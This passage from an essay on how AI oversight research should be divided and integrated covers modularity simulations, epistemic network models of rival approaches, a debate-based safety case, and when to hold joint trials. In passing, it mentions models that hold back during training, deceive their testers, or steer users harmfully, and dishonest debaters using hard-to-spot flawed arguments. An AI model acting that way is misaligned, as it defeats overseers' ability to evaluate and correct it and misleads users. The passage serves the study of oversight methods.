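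The hardest condition for oversight methods to meet is that each part can be judged alone. If a part's score in isolation has a correlation of only 0.5 with its contribution to the working system, choosing by that score captures half the gain, or 11.6 points. That is no better than choosing among five whole systems with an accurate final test. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap suggests that correlations can be this low. But oversight researchers often lack an accurate final test too, and a poor one reduces the gain from comparing whole systems in the same way.

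### Dividing a system in the wrong place

Even a team that meets these conditions has to know where one part ends and another begins. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated what happens when designers guess wrong. Their imaginary firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in five true groups of six. The value of each decision depends mainly on others in its group, with a few links between groups. The designers don't know the true groups and divide the decisions equally among some number of teams. In each period, every team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that improves its own part's score.

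Performance runs from 0 to 1 and starts at about 0.5. After 100 periods, the averages over 100 simulations were:

| How the designers divided the 30 decisions | Performance |
|---|---|
| One team for everything | 0.663 |
| Five teams, matching the true groups | 0.680 |
| Thirty teams with one decision each | 0.565–0.575 |

With 30 teams, each team's improvements disrupted the others' work, and performance rose and fell with little progress after the tenth period. The single team improved slowly because it tried only one change at a time, but it reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods. Three or six teams did about as well as five, so a slightly wrong division did little harm.

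Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know a system's true structure should err on the side of integration. Their evidence is strongest at the extremes, but thirty teams did badly largely because designers can have 25 teams too many and only four too few. In a version where firms could also copy parts from one another, each team too many lowered performance by 0.0075 and each team too few lowered it by 0.0059. Their test overstates the statistical significance of that difference because it divides by the difference between the two standard errors instead of combining them.

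The advice also depends on how much time is available. After 25 periods, the single team and the 30 teams were both well behind the five teams. The advice reverses when firms only copy better parts from one another and never adjust their own. In that case, dividing too finely did less harm than dividing too little.

Oversight teams do both kinds of work. Replacing a debate's judge with a newer model resembles copying a better part, so it suits a fine division of work. Revising a critic, a judge and a probe at the same time, each for its own score, is closer to the case of the 30 teams. Anyone doing this needs to check the whole system's results before keeping a change.

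### Keeping rival approaches alive

Researchers can also split into groups that try different approaches to the same part. Attempts that start from the same ideas tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the gain from making several. If the outcomes of five attempts have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from choosing the best one is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

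The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long such camps should last, using stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had relied on a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly, and the field took about 30 years to correct the mistake.

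*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model of this problem and tests it more widely. Doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know the new one is better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better so far, then updates that belief using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. When all the doctors see one another's results, an unlucky run can persuade everyone to drop the new treatment, and then nobody gets the results that would reveal the mistake. When each doctor hears from only two others, some usually keep trying the new treatment, and the community more often reaches the right answer, though more slowly.

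Stubborn researchers can preserve variety in the same way. But Zollman found in 2010 that a community whose members are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree. Communities benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough to test each approach properly and then ends.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings, with up to 100 researchers and success rates of up to 70% for the better treatment. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the treatments; otherwise it just slowed learning.

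Some oversight experiments may fall within that narrow range, since tests with human judges are expensive and often small. Research on debate also came close to repeating the ulcer story. If everyone had taken Parrish and colleagues' two negative results from 2022 as final, nobody would have run Khan and colleagues' more successful debates two years later. To prevent this, a funder can pay one group to continue with an unpopular approach while researchers still read each other's results.

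### How alignment teams have divided the work

Some early alignment plans already combined techniques. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reviewed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Most of them paired a training method with a way of checking the model, such as debate with tools for inspecting the model's internals. Comparing whole proposals shows whether each one addresses every major problem. But Hubinger compared them by argument rather than experiment, so the review gave no evidence on how one proposal's training method would work with another's checks.

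In 2022, DeepMind divided its alignment work by how developed an idea was. Its Alignment Team ran many small projects and used conceptual arguments to decide whether an idea could plausibly work on much more capable systems. This was fast but gave the team less empirical feedback. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects that applied the most promising approaches to the strongest models available. It also planned how to combine methods, so that people supervising a model could use strong interpretability tools if someone developed them.

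Testing alignment techniques in small, separate projects lets researchers try many of them before taking on the larger work of integration. The weakness is in choosing which ones to integrate, because a method that helps only in combination with another may look like a failure when tested alone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, starts from the argument it would eventually need to make. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains how the institute's alignment team divides a case based on debate into smaller claims, so that different researchers can work on them in parallel:

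| Claim | Examples of the research it needs |
|---|---|
| If neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, both are honest | Debate rules that stop a dishonest debater from winning with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find |
| Training has actually reached that point | Ways to tell whether a model is holding back during training, such as searching its internals for inputs that would make it misbehave |
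| The model stays safe when people use it many times | Ways to prevent a series of individually reasonable answers from steering a user in a harmful direction |

The team wants to turn each claim into either a precise theoretical statement or a clear test, then fund as many attempts at each as possible. Pfau presents this as a middle course between relying on test questions, which can't cover every situation, and proving that a model always obeys a specification, which looks too hard. He expects much the same problems to remain if another oversight method replaces debate. The team had a draft safety case in April 2025, and Buhl and colleagues published a sketch of one later that year.

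The plan follows the logic of options, except that the values of the claims can't simply be added, because the whole argument fails if any claim is false. Suppose that two of the claims each have a 90% chance of being true and the third has a 20% chance, all independently. The argument then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 16% chance of holding. Making one of the stronger claims certain raises this only to 18%, while raising the weakest to 50% brings it to about 41%. Parallel attempts at each claim are still useful, but someone has to consider the whole argument to see where they would help most.

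The claims can also depend on one another. For example, Kenton and colleagues' word limit on critiques changed the rules of debate, so a theorist would have had to recheck any proof about the original rules. People working on debate theory and people training debaters therefore need to share results as they work.

### Whether the field is too divided

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, argue that alignment research has split into two communities that communicate too little. Behavioural approaches, in which they include debate and learning from human feedback, use only a model's inputs and outputs. Representational approaches, which include most interpretability research, examine what happens inside the model. They say the vast majority of work has used only one of the two, which leaves models more vulnerable to misalignment, especially when a model deceives the people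 testing it.

Most of their evidence for the split comes from other researchers' descriptions. They quote Bereska and Gavves, who reviewed interpretability for AI safety and found that the field's "diverging terminology" inhibits collaboration. They also quote Zhang and colleagues, who described research on explaining models through their inputs or internals as fragmented. Burden and colleagues reported similar isolation among people who evaluate behaviour, so there are also barriers within behavioural evaluation. Reis and La Cava add a practical cause. Many leading developers don't release their models' weights, so outside researchers can study only those models' behaviour.

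These are informed opinions, but the paper does not measure the division. Its only graph shows growth in the number of AI alignment publications in PubMed, a medical database, which does not show whether the field is divided. Counting how often each community cites the other, or how many projects use both approaches, would test the claim more directly. There are also counterexamples. The paper itself lists several studies that combine the approaches, including the 2025 auditing game, and Anthropic's recent safety reports include both behavioural tests and analyses of a model's internals.

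Even if measurements showed that the research is divided, the division would not necessarily be harmful. Specialists in any nearly decomposable field work mostly with one another, as Simon observed of departments within an organisation. Division does harm when researchers duplicate work, miss useful combinations or can't use one another's results. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap may be an example of the last problem.

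Reis and La Cava propose what they call integrated alignment frameworks, in which behavioural and internal methods run together and each affects how people interpret the other's results. They also recommend that the field adopt:

- shared conferences and journals, and tutorials that explain one group's terms to the other
- open model weights, or secure access for approved researchers where companies won't publish them
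- shared computing resources, and a public database of known misalignments and exploits, modelled on one that cybersecurity specialists use

Most of these steps make it easier to exchange results without having to merge methods or training. Rosenstock and colleagues found that more communication does harm only under unusual conditions, so these steps carry little of the risk in Zollman's model. Publishing weights is the exception, since it also helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

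Integrated frameworks need stronger evidence. Reis and La Cava acknowledge that running several methods takes more computing power, makes the results harder to interpret, and accumulates false alarms. If four independent methods each wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, at least one method will flag about 19% of them (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). They recommend comparing integrated frameworks with single methods on how many kinds of misalignment they detect and how well they withstand deliberate deception, then weighing any gain against these drawbacks. Until those comparisons are made, the case for deep integration rests on a few early studies and on analogies with immune systems and cybersecurity.

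### Three times to combine

Teams that work apart can join their methods at the end, join rough versions early, or keep working apart and hold regular joint trials. Each schedule delays the discovery of different problems:

| When the methods meet | Problems found early | Problems found late |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | Weaknesses of each method alone | Interfaces that don't fit, interactions, a wrong division of the work |
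| Early, in rough form | Poor fit between the methods | The limits of each method, and better partners that nobody tried |
| At regular trials | Most weaknesses and most poor fits | Problems that appear between trials or only after long joint training |

Intel's Itanium processor shows what can go wrong when separately designed parts are combined. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a press account in which a team of up to 500 people split into groups that designed separate modules without knowing exactly how these would fit together. Each group made progress by its own measure, but when the team first assembled the modules, in mid-1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically. Intel solved this only by adopting a new manufacturing process. Engineers then found that speeding up the signals in one module disrupted others, so one change could create work for several hundred people.

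Joining rough versions early would have revealed the size problem sooner. But an early combination can fail for reasons that will soon disappear. A debate whose judge is too weak to follow it may look useless, and the team can't easily tell whether debate or the judge is at fault. If the combination works moderately well, the team may settle on it and never try better ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal saw this in their simulations, where too much integration could lock a firm into an inferior design.

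Regular trials avoid the worst of both, but they take time from other work, so a team has to decide how often to hold them. Suppose each trial costs *c* weeks of the team's work, problems of fit arise at a rate of λ per week, and each undetected problem wastes a fraction *d* of the team's work until the next trial. With trials every *T* weeks, a problem goes unnoticed for *T*/2 weeks on average. The total cost per week is *c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2, which is lowest when

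*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*d*))

If a trial takes one week, a new problem arises every 26 weeks and each problem wastes half the team's work, the best interval between trials is about ten weeks. These inputs are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own. Rough estimates will do, because the best interval varies with the square root of a trial's length, so misjudging that length by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two. Teams also need fresh test cases for each trial, or they will gradually fit their methods to the old ones.

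Rapid progress in AI shortens the best interval. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model can change how the methods work together. If problems of fit arise four times as often, the best interval in the example falls from ten weeks to five. AI agents can also run many of the trials, as they did in AuditBench. If they cut the cost of a trial by three quarters, the interval halves again, to about two and a half weeks.

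Advances in models can also be a reason to wait before combining techniques. More capable agents may make better use of auditing tools that today's agents misuse, and a system tuned to this year's models may need rebuilding for next year's. But developers decide when to release a model, and they may do so before oversight researchers finish. An unfinished combination may then be of little use, just as a safety case with one unproven claim doesn't establish that a model is safe. Rough joint trials at least give developers some evidence about the methods available at the time.

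How long a team can wait also depends on how quickly its results go out of date. The developers of a quotation checker lose little by joining a debate project late. A team that plans to use probes to audit a model trained by debate has much less freedom to wait, because it has to check or refit the probes whenever the model changes.
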